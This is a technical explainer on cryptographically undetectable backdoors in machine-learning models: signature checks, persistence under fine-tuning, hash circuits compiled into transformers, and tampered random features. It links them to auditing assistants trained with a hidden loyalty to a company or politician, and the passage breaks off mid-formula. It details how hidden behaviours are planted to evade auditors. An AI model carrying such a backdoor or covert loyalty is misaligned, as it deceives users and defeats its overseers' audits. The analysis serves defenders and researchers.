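# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and what they imply for dispositions trained into AI models

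## Backdoors, dispositions and what "undetectable" means

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a deliberate change that makes the model behave differently on inputs containing a trigger and normally on all others. The trigger may be a word, a pattern of pixels or a small change to a number. For years, some researchers published ways of hiding backdoors and others published ways of finding them, but neither group could prove that its methods would keep working. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to prove that whoever controls a model's training can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find, provided that certain computational problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

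A related worry is that someone who helps train an AI assistant could teach it to serve one company or one politician while it appears to serve its user. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, call this a secret loyalty, and they built working examples by ordinary training on doctored conversations. The 2022 theorems prove that undetectable backdoors exist, which looks like bad news for auditors. Does this make an audit for a secret loyalty hopeless when the loyalty came from the training data?

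The theorems alone don't support that inference. They cover particular ways of building a model, and a loyalty taught by example may fall outside them. Much depends on the installation channel, the route by which information about the hidden behaviour reaches the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) distinguishes between the labels on training examples, the training inputs, the random numbers used in training, and the weights themselves. How often the behaviour appears and what the auditor can inspect also matter.

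### Two running examples

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. A program shows the network examples, compares its answers with the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. In a poisoning attack, someone who can alter some of the examples uses them to implant behaviour in the model, even though the training procedure runs as usual.

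Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate a backdoor with a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses applications based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on applications it held back, and it does well. But the firm has a secret way to alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it, and the firm can sell these approvals. The altered digits are the trigger. The trigger rule is the function that determines whether an application contains the trigger, and the backdoor key is the secret that lets the firm work out the right digits for each customer. The bank's test doesn't reveal the backdoor because an application almost never contains the trigger by chance.

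The other example is an assistant that quietly favours one company. Suppose somebody fine-tunes it on conversations that rate this company's products slightly above its rivals' and summarise its lawsuits briefly and mildly, but its rivals' lawsuits at length. The assistant then has a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. Nobody needs a key to trigger it. A user who asks which accounting software to buy gets a biased answer, and so does a user who asks for a history of the industry.

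Many cases lie between the two. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained encourage a user to take extreme actions in favour of a particular politician, but only when the conversation shows that the user already holds extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. This condition depends on the meaning of the conversation, so countless different conversations satisfy it. Lamerton and Roger define such a narrow loyalty as a measurable increase, relative to a baseline, in the probability of outputs favouring the chosen person, which occurs only under the activating condition. They place fixed-trigger backdoors and loyalties on a spectrum, where a backdoor gradually becomes a loyalty as the hidden behaviour becomes active in more circumstances.

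### Efficient tests and hard problems

In the 2022 theorems, "undetectable" means that no efficient test can detect the backdoor. A computation is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the size $n$ of the problem, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For $n = 100$, a laptop finishes $n^3$ steps, or a million, at once, but no computer will finish $2^n$ steps, or about $10^{30}$. Cryptographers look for problems where the honest user's work grows polynomially with $n$ while the attacker's grows exponentially.

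The basic ingredient is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert given only its output for a randomly chosen input. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, because computing the product is quick but recovering the primes seems to take an enormous search. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also establish that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026) still ranked P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. A claim that a backdoor is "provably undetectable" is therefore always conditional. Cryptographers prove that any successful test for the backdoor would yield an efficient algorithm for a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve efficiently.

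Hardness conjectures do sometimes fall. The exponential-time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula has a solution, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$, where $n$ counts the variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. The new algorithm, as described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), handles a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses in time

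$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. It still grows faster than any multiple of $\log n$, so the running time exceeds every polynomial. The backdoor theorems rely on the weaker assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for their chosen problems, which the refutation does not contradict. But that assumption is also unproven and could also turn out to be false.

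Cryptographers measure a test by its advantage. Let $P_n$ be the population of clean models and $Q_n$ the population of backdoored ones, and let $A$ be an efficient test, a distinguisher, that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". Its advantage is

$$\left|\Pr_{Z \sim P_n}[A(Z)=1] - \Pr_{Z \sim Q_n}[A(Z)=1]\right|.$$

A test that flags 90 per cent of backdoored models has zero advantage if it also flags 90 per cent of clean ones. A test that flags 52 per cent of backdoored models and 50 per cent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.02. If a fair coin decides which kind of model the auditor receives, an auditor who follows this second test will be right 51 per cent of the time.

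Even an advantage this small adds up over many models. An auditor who tests 2,500 models from the same population will flag about 1,300 if they are all backdoored and about 1,250 if they are all clean. Chance variation is about 25 either way, so the gap is two standard deviations. The number of models needed grows roughly as one over the square of the advantage, so an advantage of $2^{-128}$ would require about $2^{256}$ models, far too many to test.

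For this reason, the formal definition counts two populations as computationally indistinguishable only if every efficient test has an advantage that shrinks faster than every inverse polynomial ($1/n$, $1/n^2$, $1/n^3$ and so on) as $n$ grows. Two populations can meet this definition even if every model in one obeys the holder of a secret key and no model in the other does.

### Rules that a learner can and cannot pick up

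Learning a rule from examples is a different problem from telling two populations apart. The trigger rule is a function $V$ that assigns 1 to marked inputs and 0 to the rest. A learner sees random inputs with their labels and tries to predict the labels of new ones. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard textbook definition, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class of rules is efficiently learnable if a single algorithm works for every rule in the class and every distribution of inputs. For any error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ the user chooses, the algorithm must run in time polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, produce a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

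Take a simple class of rules. The loan form has 100 boxes to tick, and the rule marks a form whenever one particular box has a tick. A learner can keep a list of all 100 candidate rules and strike out those that disagree with an example. A standard counting bound gives the number of examples that suffice for a class of $H$ rules:

$$m = \frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $H = 100$ and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at one per cent, $m$ is about 920. The learner goes through the list once for each example and finishes in a fraction of a second.

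Now replace the boxes with a rule that depends on a secret 128-bit key through a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers know how to build one from any one-way function. There are $2^{128}$ possible keys, so the same formula gives about 9,300 examples, which is still a modest number. These examples contain enough information to determine the rule almost exactly. But if the function is secure, no efficient algorithm can find the rule from them, because checking all $2^{128}$ keys is infeasible and no shortcut exists.

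Attackers, like defenders, can have information without being able to use it. Training on labelled examples is itself a learning algorithm, so if no efficient learner can pick up a rule from labels, poisoned labels alone will not teach it to a model. Kaneko bases an argument about poisoning on this fact.

### The 2022 definition

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor by three algorithms. All are efficient, and $n$ sets the level of security.

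- Train is the honest procedure. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and returns a classifier $h$ whose output is $+1$ or $-1$, say "approve" or "refuse".
- Backdoor draws from the same distribution and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a backdoor key $bk$.
- Activate takes an input $x$ and the key and returns an altered input $x'$.

Two conditions make this a backdoor. The alteration must be small, and it must flip the answer:

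$$x' = \text{Activate}(x; bk), \qquad \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \gamma, \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the classifiers that Backdoor outputs are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train outputs. The definition doesn't restrict how Backdoor produces its classifiers. It may set the weights by hand, tamper with the random starting point or, in principle, poison the data.

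The backdoored classifier must therefore be as accurate as the honest one, because otherwise measuring accuracy would reveal the backdoor. Marked inputs must also be vanishingly rare in $\mathcal{D}$. The inputs must be long enough that the space of possible triggers is too large to search, which in practice means they have room for more than $n$ bits. If the only possible triggers were the last two digits of the loan amount, the bank could find the backdoor by trying all 100 endings on a refused application.

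Researchers have known for a decade that tiny changes to an image can make even a clean network misread it. Anyone may find these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, but producing a backdoor's trigger requires the key. The 2022 result also applies to training procedures that guarantee a classifier free of adversarial examples. The backdoored version then has an adversarial example near every input, and no efficient test can tell it from the robust original.

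The strength of the guarantee depends on what the distinguisher can access. Black-box undetectability holds against a distinguisher that can only submit inputs and read outputs, while white-box undetectability holds against one that has the complete description of the model, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version, for an auditor who sees only averages such as the overall error rate. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* links the two main versions to two kinds of customer. A company without its own experts hands over data and tests the returned model from outside. A company with the expertise but not the computers specifies the architecture and training procedure, then inspects the result closely. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues,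 2026) points out that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger, because a distinguisher that has the weights can also run every query. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues achieves the black-box property for any classifier by using digital signatures, and the white-box property for simple networks with one hidden layer by tampering with the random numbers used in training.

A last property is non-replicability, which means that seeing examples of the backdoor in use does not help anyone else use it. If a journalist buys a hundred doctored applications from the crooked firm, they should not help her doctor another one herself. The formal definition compares two attackers. Both have the model, but only the first can ask Activate for altered versions of as many inputs as it can process. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker of the first kind, there is one of the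 second kind that is almost as likely to find two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. An attacker does not succeed by returning one of the altered inputs it received. The definition compares the attackers' chances instead of requiring them to be zero because the model may have natural adversarial examples that anyone could find.

The signature-based backdoor is non-replicable, but the one hidden in random numbers can be replicated. Activate adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

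### Undetectable compared with what, and by whom

A claim that a backdoor is undetectable is incomplete unless it specifies the reference distribution, which is the population of clean models used for comparison, and the distinguisher's access to the model. Changing either can make an undetectable backdoor obvious, even though the model is the same.

Whether a backdoor is undetectable depends partly on what the auditor can access. In the signature-based construction, an auditor who can only query the original and backdoored classifiers will not find any input on which they disagree. But the backdoored classifier's files contain extra components for checking signatures, which are not hidden. For the construction with tampered random numbers, the proof holds even if the auditor sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers. It does not cover a customer who supplies the random numbers,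 because the firm could not then tamper with them.

Undetectability is defined by comparison with a reference distribution of models, so a backdoor can be undetectable even when its behaviour is easy to observe. Suppose the honest training procedure, Train, already produces classifiers that approve every application ending in 77, and let Backdoor be the same procedure. The backdoor is then perfectly undetectable with respect to Train, because the two populations are identical, but anybody who tries a few endings will find it. At the other extreme, an auditor may hold a trusted copy of one clean model, saved before a suspect employee had access to it. The reference population then has a single member, and comparing the two files exposes any change to the weights.

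It is unclear which models an assistant that favours one company should be compared with. The comparison could be with the model before fine-tuning, the same model fine-tuned on the same conversations minus the doctored ones, or the assistants that other developers sell. Honest assistants also differ in how warmly they describe a given firm, because their training texts differ. Lamerton and Roger used the untouched models as their baseline and put them through the same audits as the altered ones. Auditors who did not know which politician to ask about could not reliably tell the two apart by querying them. This shows that a few techniques failed to detect the loyalty in a few models, which is much weaker than a proof that every efficient test must fail. An automated monitor that read the training data, however, did pick out poisoned examples.

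Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could meet their standard of undetectability. They note that corrupting the training data might in principle plant a backdoor, but existing defences, which look for statistical traces of the corrupted examples in the trained network, suggest that it would probably be detectable. They make this remark in passing and do not prove it, but it deserves some weight because they proved the undetectability theorems and because training data is the route by which a loyalty would most easily enter a model.

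### Five tasks for a defender

People who say that a backdoor "cannot be found" may have any of several tasks in mind.

| Task | Loan classifier | Assistant that favours one company |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting: telling that the model is backdoored | Deciding whether the delivered classifier has a backdoor at all | Deciding whether somebody has tilted the assistant |
| Eliciting: producing a trigger | Writing an application that the backdoor approves | Finding a question that brings out the tilt |
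| Reconstructing: recovering the trigger rule | Stating which digits count as a mark | Stating whom the assistant favours, and when |
| Recognising: spotting a trigger on arrival | Flagging a marked application as it comes in | Flagging a conversation in which the tilt is at work |
| Removing: getting rid of the behaviour | Ending up with a classifier on which marks have no effect | Ending up with an assistant that treats firms alike |

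Success at one task sometimes makes another possible. For example, a defender who has reconstructed the trigger rule can recognise triggers by running the rule on each input. But a defender who fails at one task can often still succeed at another. Suppose the defender has the weights of a model with the signature-based backdoor. Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The defender can therefore find the signature check in the weights, read the trigger rule from it and flag every marked application. The backdoor is still unelicitable, because the defender cannot write a marked application.

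If the backdoor was planted by tampering with the random numbers, detecting it is infeasible even for a defender who has all the weights. But eliciting the backdoored behavior becomes trivial once the defender has seen one application before and after it was altered to trigger the backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues studied recognition because the 2022 theorems had ruled out detection. In their setting, the defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether the input triggers a backdoor. They prove that an efficient defence exists for every efficiently learnable class of functions, provided that the attacker's method works for a randomly chosen trigger. Kaneko is explicit that the reconstruction result assumes the defender already has a supply of labelled triggers, and that it does not address detection, elicitation or removal. A defender may have no triggers from which to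 recover the backdoor's rule.

A backdoor can sometimes be removed even if nobody can detect it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that, for certain kinds of prediction task, a defender can neutralise tampering without ever learning whether it was there. They compare this to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. In their example, a tax authority buys a fraud classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier might sell a service that gets a fraudulent return past the classifier through a tiny change in how the address is written, or it might build in a secret list of favoured people whose returns always pass. The proofs depend on the true answers having a simple mathematical structure, such as lying close to a linear function of the input. Nobody has shown that a conversational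 assistant's answers have this kind of structure, so the result does not provide a way to remove a suspected hidden loyalty from one.

For the assistant, the order of difficulty is nearly the reverse of that in the signature-based case. If the tilt is broad, ordinary questions are enough to elicit it. Detecting it is harder, because an auditor who reads one flattering answer about the company has quite possibly seen the disposition at work but cannot yet tell it from an honest opinion.

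## Backdoors built from digital signatures

The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues adds a backdoor to a finished classifier without retraining it or looking at its training data. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update comes from them. A phone checks the signature on an update before installing it, and only the company can produce a signature that passes. The backdoored classifier runs the same kind of check on every input, and an input that passes can determine the classifier's answer.

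### Keys, signatures and forgeries

A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms.

- Gen draws random numbers and outputs two keys: a secret signing key $sk$ and a public verification key $vk$.
- Sign takes $sk$ and a message $m$ and outputs a signature $\sigma$, which is a string of bits.
- Verify takes $vk$, $m$ and $\sigma$, and accepts or rejects.

The signature depends on the whole message, so nobody can reuse it on a different message. Cryptographers define security with a game. The attacker gets $vk$ and may ask the signer to sign as many messages as it has time for, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. It wins if it outputs a message-signature pair that Verify accepts and that it did not get from the signer. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker's chance of winning is negligible, in the same sense as a distinguisher's advantage.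 "Strongly" means that even a new signature on an already signed message counts as a win.

Digital signature schemes exist if one-way functions do. The signature-based backdoor needs only the assumption that one-way functions exist, which *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) calls the minimal cryptographic assumption.

### The construction on a loan application

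Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler backdoor that uses no cryptography. The firm splits the numbers in an input into $n$ groups and picks $n$ secret bits at random, one per group. Each bit determines whether its group must contain an odd or even count of non-negative numbers, and an input triggers the backdoor if every group meets its requirement. Any given input does so with probability $2^{-n}$, but the firm can make any input a trigger by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. However, the secret bits are stored in the network, where anyone can read them. Someone who knows the grouping can also work them out from a single input that triggers the backdoor.

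A signature removes this weakness. The construction treats each input as three parts $(w, y, \sigma)$, where $w$ is the bulk of the application, $y$ is one bit that states the desired answer, and $\sigma$ is a candidate signature on $w$ and $y$ together. If $h$ is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if Verify}(vk,(w,y),\sigma)\ \text{accepts},\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

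With $+1$ for "approve", the firm sets $y=0$ to buy an approval and $y=1$ to force a refusal. The backdoor key is $sk$.

A form with five short fields has no room for a signature. A signature in Ed25519, a widely used compact scheme, is 512 bits long, which would take about 154 decimal digits to write. So suppose the bank's form also lists the applicant's last 600 transactions, and each amount encodes one bit by whether its last digit is odd or even. The first amount encodes $y$, the next 512 encode $\sigma$, and everything else on the form is $w$.

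To doctor an application from a Ms Ortiz, the firm sets $y=0$, signs $(w,y)$ with its secret key, and changes each amount that has the wrong parity by a penny. It raises even final digits and lowers odd ones, so no other digit changes. About half the amounts will already have the right parity by chance, which leaves about 256 to change. When Ms Ortiz submits the form, the original classifier computes its answer, which might be a refusal. In parallel, the verification circuit reads $w$, $y$ and $\sigma$ and accepts the signature. A final selector then outputs the approval that $y$ specifies instead of the refusal.

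If Ms Ortiz corrects her income afterwards, $w$ changes and the signature is no longer valid. Her brother can't copy her 513 parities onto his own form, because they encode a signature of her details, not his. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a few wrong bits can be corrected, could make the trigger less brittle.

### Finding a difference means forging a signature

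The two classifiers can differ only where Verify accepts. An input on which they disagree therefore contains a valid signature, and the proof turns this observation into a recipe for forgery. Suppose an efficient algorithm $F$ takes the complete description of $\tilde h$, weights included, and finds such an input with probability $p$. A forger who has only the public key $vk$ can then proceed as follows:

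1. Train an honest classifier $h$.
2. Attach a verification circuit containing $vk$, which gives a correctly distributed $\tilde h$.
3. Run $F$ on $\tilde h$.
4. Read the message and the signature off the input that $F$ returns.

The forger succeeds with probability $p$ and never needs $sk$. If the signature scheme is secure, $p$ must be negligible.

Black-box undetectability follows quickly. Let $A$ be a distinguisher that sends queries to one of the two models. Until it happens to send a validly signed input, both models give it exactly the same answers, so it behaves the same way with either. Writing $A^h$ for $A$ with query access to $h$,

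$$\left|\Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]\right| \le \Pr[A \text{ sends a validly signed input}].$$

A forger could run $A$, check each query with Verify and keep the first that passes, so the right-hand side is negligible too. The bank's accuracy test can't detect the backdoor either, because its held-out applications are more queries of the same kind. If genuine applications carried valid signatures at any noticeable rate, someone could forge signatures by collecting applications.

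In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built this backdoor for image classifiers, hiding the message and signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the clean and backdoored classifiers both scored 80.11 per cent on images without a valid signature. The backdoored classifier's score fell to 1.03 per cent on images with valid signatures. A single misplaced pixel stopped the trigger from working.

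The definition does not cover how long a model takes to answer. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, extracting the message and a long signature took up to 25.8 times as long as the smallest classifier's own work. A customer who timed the answers would have had a clue to the backdoor, although the answers themselves contained none. Ngo and colleagues expect faster decoding to narrow the gap.

Non-replicability also follows from the signature game. A journalist who has bought a hundred doctored applications holds a hundred signatures on messages of her choice, which the game allows. A new application with a valid signature would be a forgery. The formal proof must also show that her purchases don't help her find the classifier's natural adversarial examples. They don't, because she could have made her own key pair, put its verification key into a copy of the model, and doctored a hundred applications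 herself. Any method that finds natural adversarial examples using the purchased applications would work equally well with these. Since the examples it finds contain no valid signature, they must exploit a weakness of the original classifier $h$, which changing the key does not affect.

None of these arguments depends on the internals of $h$, so the construction works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature. The verification circuit can be a neural network, because threshold units (units that output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value, and 0 otherwise) can reproduce any logic circuit. The firm can make this network shallow by including in the signature a transcript of every verification step, which lets the network check all the steps in parallel. Goldwasser and colleagues give a four-layer version for certain signature schemes based on lattices (regular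 grids of points in many dimensions). This version adds no depth when it is placed beside a deeper classifier.

### Inputs that are neither 0 nor 1

The proof assumes that inputs consist of zeros and ones, but most neural networks accept any number. Shamir, in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, showed how this can break a cryptographic circuit. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a unit designed to recognise the bit pattern 101:

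$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1).$$

It outputs 1 on that pattern and 0 on the other seven. Finding a secret pattern of $n$ bits takes on the order of $2^n$ attempts if the inputs must be bits, but only $n$ attempts if they can be any numbers. Each attempt sets one input to $n + 0.5$ and the rest to 0.5, and the output is positive exactly when the secret pattern has a 1 in that input's position. In the example, the input $(3.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ gives 2.5, so the first bit is 1, and $(0.5, 3.5, 0.5)$ gives 0, so the second bit is 0.

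A signature check has a similar weakness, even though it contains no secret pattern to extract. Someone might pass the check with a forged signature made of fractions, and the security of the original scheme doesn't rule this out.

Shamir also gives a repair, in which extra units push each input towards 0 or 1 and further units make the check reject whenever any input lies between 0.33 and 0.66. Anyone who can fool the repaired circuit with fractional inputs can also forge an ordinary signature. The repair adds a constant number of layers, and a number of units proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. The gap is therefore in careless implementations of the 2022 construction and not in the idea, but a working backdoor does need more than a correct translation of Verify into weights.

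### What the weights show

This construction protects the trigger but does not conceal the mechanism. The network must contain a circuit that computes Verify, a copy of $vk$, and a selector that can override the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues say explicitly that they do not try to hide the scheme from someone who can inspect the network. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, judge that someone inspecting the network would find the scheme easily.

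The lattice-based version has weights that look more like those of a trained network, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, without proof, that some versions might be harder to spot. A bank that finds the circuit can disconnect the selector and get the original classifier back.

### Surviving further training

Many customers never inspect the weights but do adjust them, for example by fine-tuning the classifier on their own recent loans. The standard method is gradient descent. For each weight, the program works out how fast the loss, a measure of error, would change if that weight alone moved slightly. These rates of change form the gradient $\nabla \ell(\mathbf{w})$. The program then takes a small step against it:

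$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} - \eta\, \nabla \ell(\mathbf{w}),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the gradient is exactly zero, the weights don't move, however many steps the program takes.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can give any neural network this property, which they call persistence. For every network $N$ there is a network $N'$ that computes the same function, is larger by only a constant factor, has one extra layer, and has zero gradient under every loss. Building $N'$ takes time proportional to the size of $N$.

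The construction uses threshold units. It places three copies of $N$ side by side and adds one output unit that takes a majority vote:

$$v_1 + v_2 + v_3 \ge \tfrac{3}{2}.$$

Changing one weight inside a copy can spoil that copy's answer, but the other two outvote it. Small changes to the vote's own weights or threshold don't matter either, because the sum is 0 or 3 when the copies agree, and any threshold between those values gives the same result. A small enough change to any single weight therefore leaves every output the same, so every entry in the gradient is zero. Changing weights in two copies at once could alter the output, but the gradient measures only the effect of changing one weight at a time.

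"Every loss" here means every loss computed from the network's outputs. The proof does not cover weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training programs also use and that pulls weights towards zero regardless of the outputs. If decay shrank the three coefficients in the vote from 1 to below one half while the threshold stayed at 3/2, the vote could never pass and the network would output 0 for every applicant.

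The theorem also requires the attacker to control the architecture as well as the weights, and to deliver a network that is built in triplicate and uses all-or-nothing units. A bank would notice something was wrong if it had specified the architecture, or if it tried to fine-tune the classifier and found that no data had any effect on it.

A less conspicuous kind of persistence is enough for the signature backdoor to survive fine-tuning. The bank's own loans contain no valid signatures, so the verification circuit outputs 0 for all of them. If the circuit ends in a threshold unit or a ReLU, its output stays at 0 when its weights change slightly, so no gradient reaches them. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that most natural versions of their construction behave this way. Fine-tuning therefore adapts the classifier to the new loans but leaves the backdoor intact.

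Ordinarily trained networks don't have zero gradients under every loss. Gradient descent gets no signal from pure threshold units, so designers choose units whose outputs respond to small changes. Training doesn't normally end at a zero gradient either. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the size of the gradient hardly fell while the language model GPT-2 trained, and rose while networks trained on ImageNet, even though the models kept improving. In two other experiments it fell, as theory would predict. Even if the gradient did reach zero under one loss, new examples would define a new loss whose gradient is generally not zero, and fine-tuning depends on this.

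The persistence theorem therefore does not cover a loyalty taught by fine-tuning, because that loyalty lies in weights that gradient descent has already moved and can move again. Experiments would have to show whether further training erases it.

### Cryptographic circuits in language models

In 2024 Draguns and co-authors extended cryptographic backdoors to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns's team compiled cryptographic functions into modules of transformer weights. Compiling means translating a program into weights step by step instead of training a network to imitate it. The resulting backdoors are unelicitable, meaning that nobody without the key can efficiently find a trigger, even with access to every weight.

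Computer logins use a similar principle. A careful website stores a hash of each password, the output of a one-way function, instead of the password itself. A thief who copies the file can test guesses but can't work backwards from the hash. Compiled layers in a language model could likewise hash part of the user's prompt, compare the result with a stored value, and switch on the hidden behaviour if the two matched. If the password were long and random, someone reading the weights could find the stored value but not the password. This simple version would be replicable, because anyone who saw the password in a log could reuse it, but a signature check would prevent that.

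Auditors cannot expose an unelicitable backdoor by the usual approach of provoking the model until it misbehaves. Neither clever prompts nor a search guided by the model's own gradients will find the trigger without breaking the cryptography. If an assistant favoured a company only after receiving such a trigger, an auditor could not observe the bias before the assistant went into use.

The auditor could still discover the circuit that checks for the trigger. Eggen and colleagues note that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable, since unelicitability concerns only the search for an input that activates the backdoor. *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (Domunco, Draguns and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 backdoors as undetectable by efficient algorithms that use activation-based interpretability, the study of a model's internal values as it runs.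 This is compatible with Eggen and colleagues' point, because an auditor can also examine the weights directly. An unexplained hash circuit would be reason enough to reject a model, regardless of what behavior it controlled.

Such circuits take up space. Domunco and colleagues compiled toy versions of Keccak, the family of functions behind the SHA-3 hashing standard, and measured the resulting circuits. With $r$ rounds of scrambling and words of $w$ bits, hashing a single block takes

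$$\text{depth} = 6r + 2, \qquad \text{width} = 275\,w.$$

SHA-3 uses 24 rounds and 64-bit words, so the formulas give 146 layers with up to 17,600 units in a layer. The constants in the formulas come from the compiler, and a different compiler might produce a smaller network. Depth also depends heavily on the choice of signature scheme, as the four-layer signature check shows.

Compiling a circuit into a model can make the model conspicuously larger. In *LM2*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small story-writing model into Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion weights. On ordinary text the added layers output exactly zero, and the original model works as before, apart from rounding. On special tokens (tokens are the units of text that a model processes), the added layers take over and mute the original ones, much as a valid signature overrides the loan classifier. Chawla and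 Dhiman added 40 layers in front of the original 24, and 8,192 entries to the vocabulary. The finished file takes up 18.1 gigabytes, whereas 0.8 billion weights at two bytes each would need about 1.6. Their purpose was harmless and they had no reason to hide the additions, but an attacker would have to fit the circuit into the layers and file size that the customer expects.

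## Backdoors hidden in the random numbers used for training

The signature backdoor leaves a verification circuit in the network that anyone could find, but the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues adds no circuit. The firm runs the bank's chosen training program on the bank's data and delivers a network of the expected size and shape. It tampers only with the random numbers it supplies to the program.

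### Random Fourier Features

Most networks adjust all their weights during training. Rahimi and Recht introduced a cheaper method in 2007, called Random Fourier Features, which draws the first layer at random, leaves it alone and trains only the last layer. For an application $x$ made up of $D$ numbers, the classifier computes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

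Here $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Each $g_i$ consists of $D$ independent draws from the standard bell curve, each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and sgn returns $+1$ or $-1$. Each cosine, called a feature, is a wave across the space of possible applications, where $g_i$ sets the wave's direction and frequency and $b_i$ sets its starting point. Training sets only the weights $w_i$, which determine how much each wave counts.

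The $g_i$ don't depend on the data, so the program can draw them before it reads any of the loans. This keeps the computation small and also gives the firm a chance to plant a backdoor.

### A key that flips every feature

Shifting a cosine by half a turn reverses its sign:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(t + \tfrac12)\big) = -\cos(2\pi t).$$

Suppose the firm has a key $k$ whose inner product with every $g_i$ is a half-integer, such as $0.5$, $1.5$ or $-0.5$. Adding $k$ to an application then shifts every wave by half a turn, plus a whole number of turns that has no effect. All $m$ features change sign, so their weighted sum does too, whatever weights training produced.

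A toy classifier has two inputs, three features and the key $k = (1, 2)$. Adding the key to the application $x = (1, 0)$ gives the altered application $x + k = (2, 2)$.

| $g_i$ | $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ | $b_i$ | Feature at $x$ | Feature at $x+k$ | $w_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.7, -0.1)$ | $0.5$ | $0.3$ | $1.000$ | $-1.000$ | $0.5$ |
| $(-0.9, 1.2)$ | $1.5$ | $0.1$ | $0.309$ | $-0.309$ | $1$ |
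| $(0.3, -0.4)$ | $-0.5$ | $0.1$ | $-0.809$ | $0.809$ | $0.5$ |

The weighted sum is $0.40$ before the change and $-0.40$ after it, so an approval becomes a refusal. An honestly drawn vector wouldn't produce this reversal. With $g = (0.7, 0.2)$ and $b = 0.3$, for example, the inner product with the key is $1.1$, and the feature only moves from $1.00$ to $0.81$.

If many vectors are already fixed, a short key of this kind almost certainly doesn't exist, so the firm picks the key first and then draws vectors to fit it. Making these vectors look like ordinary draws from the bell curve is difficult, and Goldwasser and colleagues use a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) to do it.

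In CLWE, a solver receives many pairs $(y, z)$. Each $y$ is a vector of $d$ draws from the bell curve, and $z$ is a number between 0 and 1. In one population, $z$ is uniformly random and has nothing to do with $y$. In the other,

$$z = \langle y, k\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

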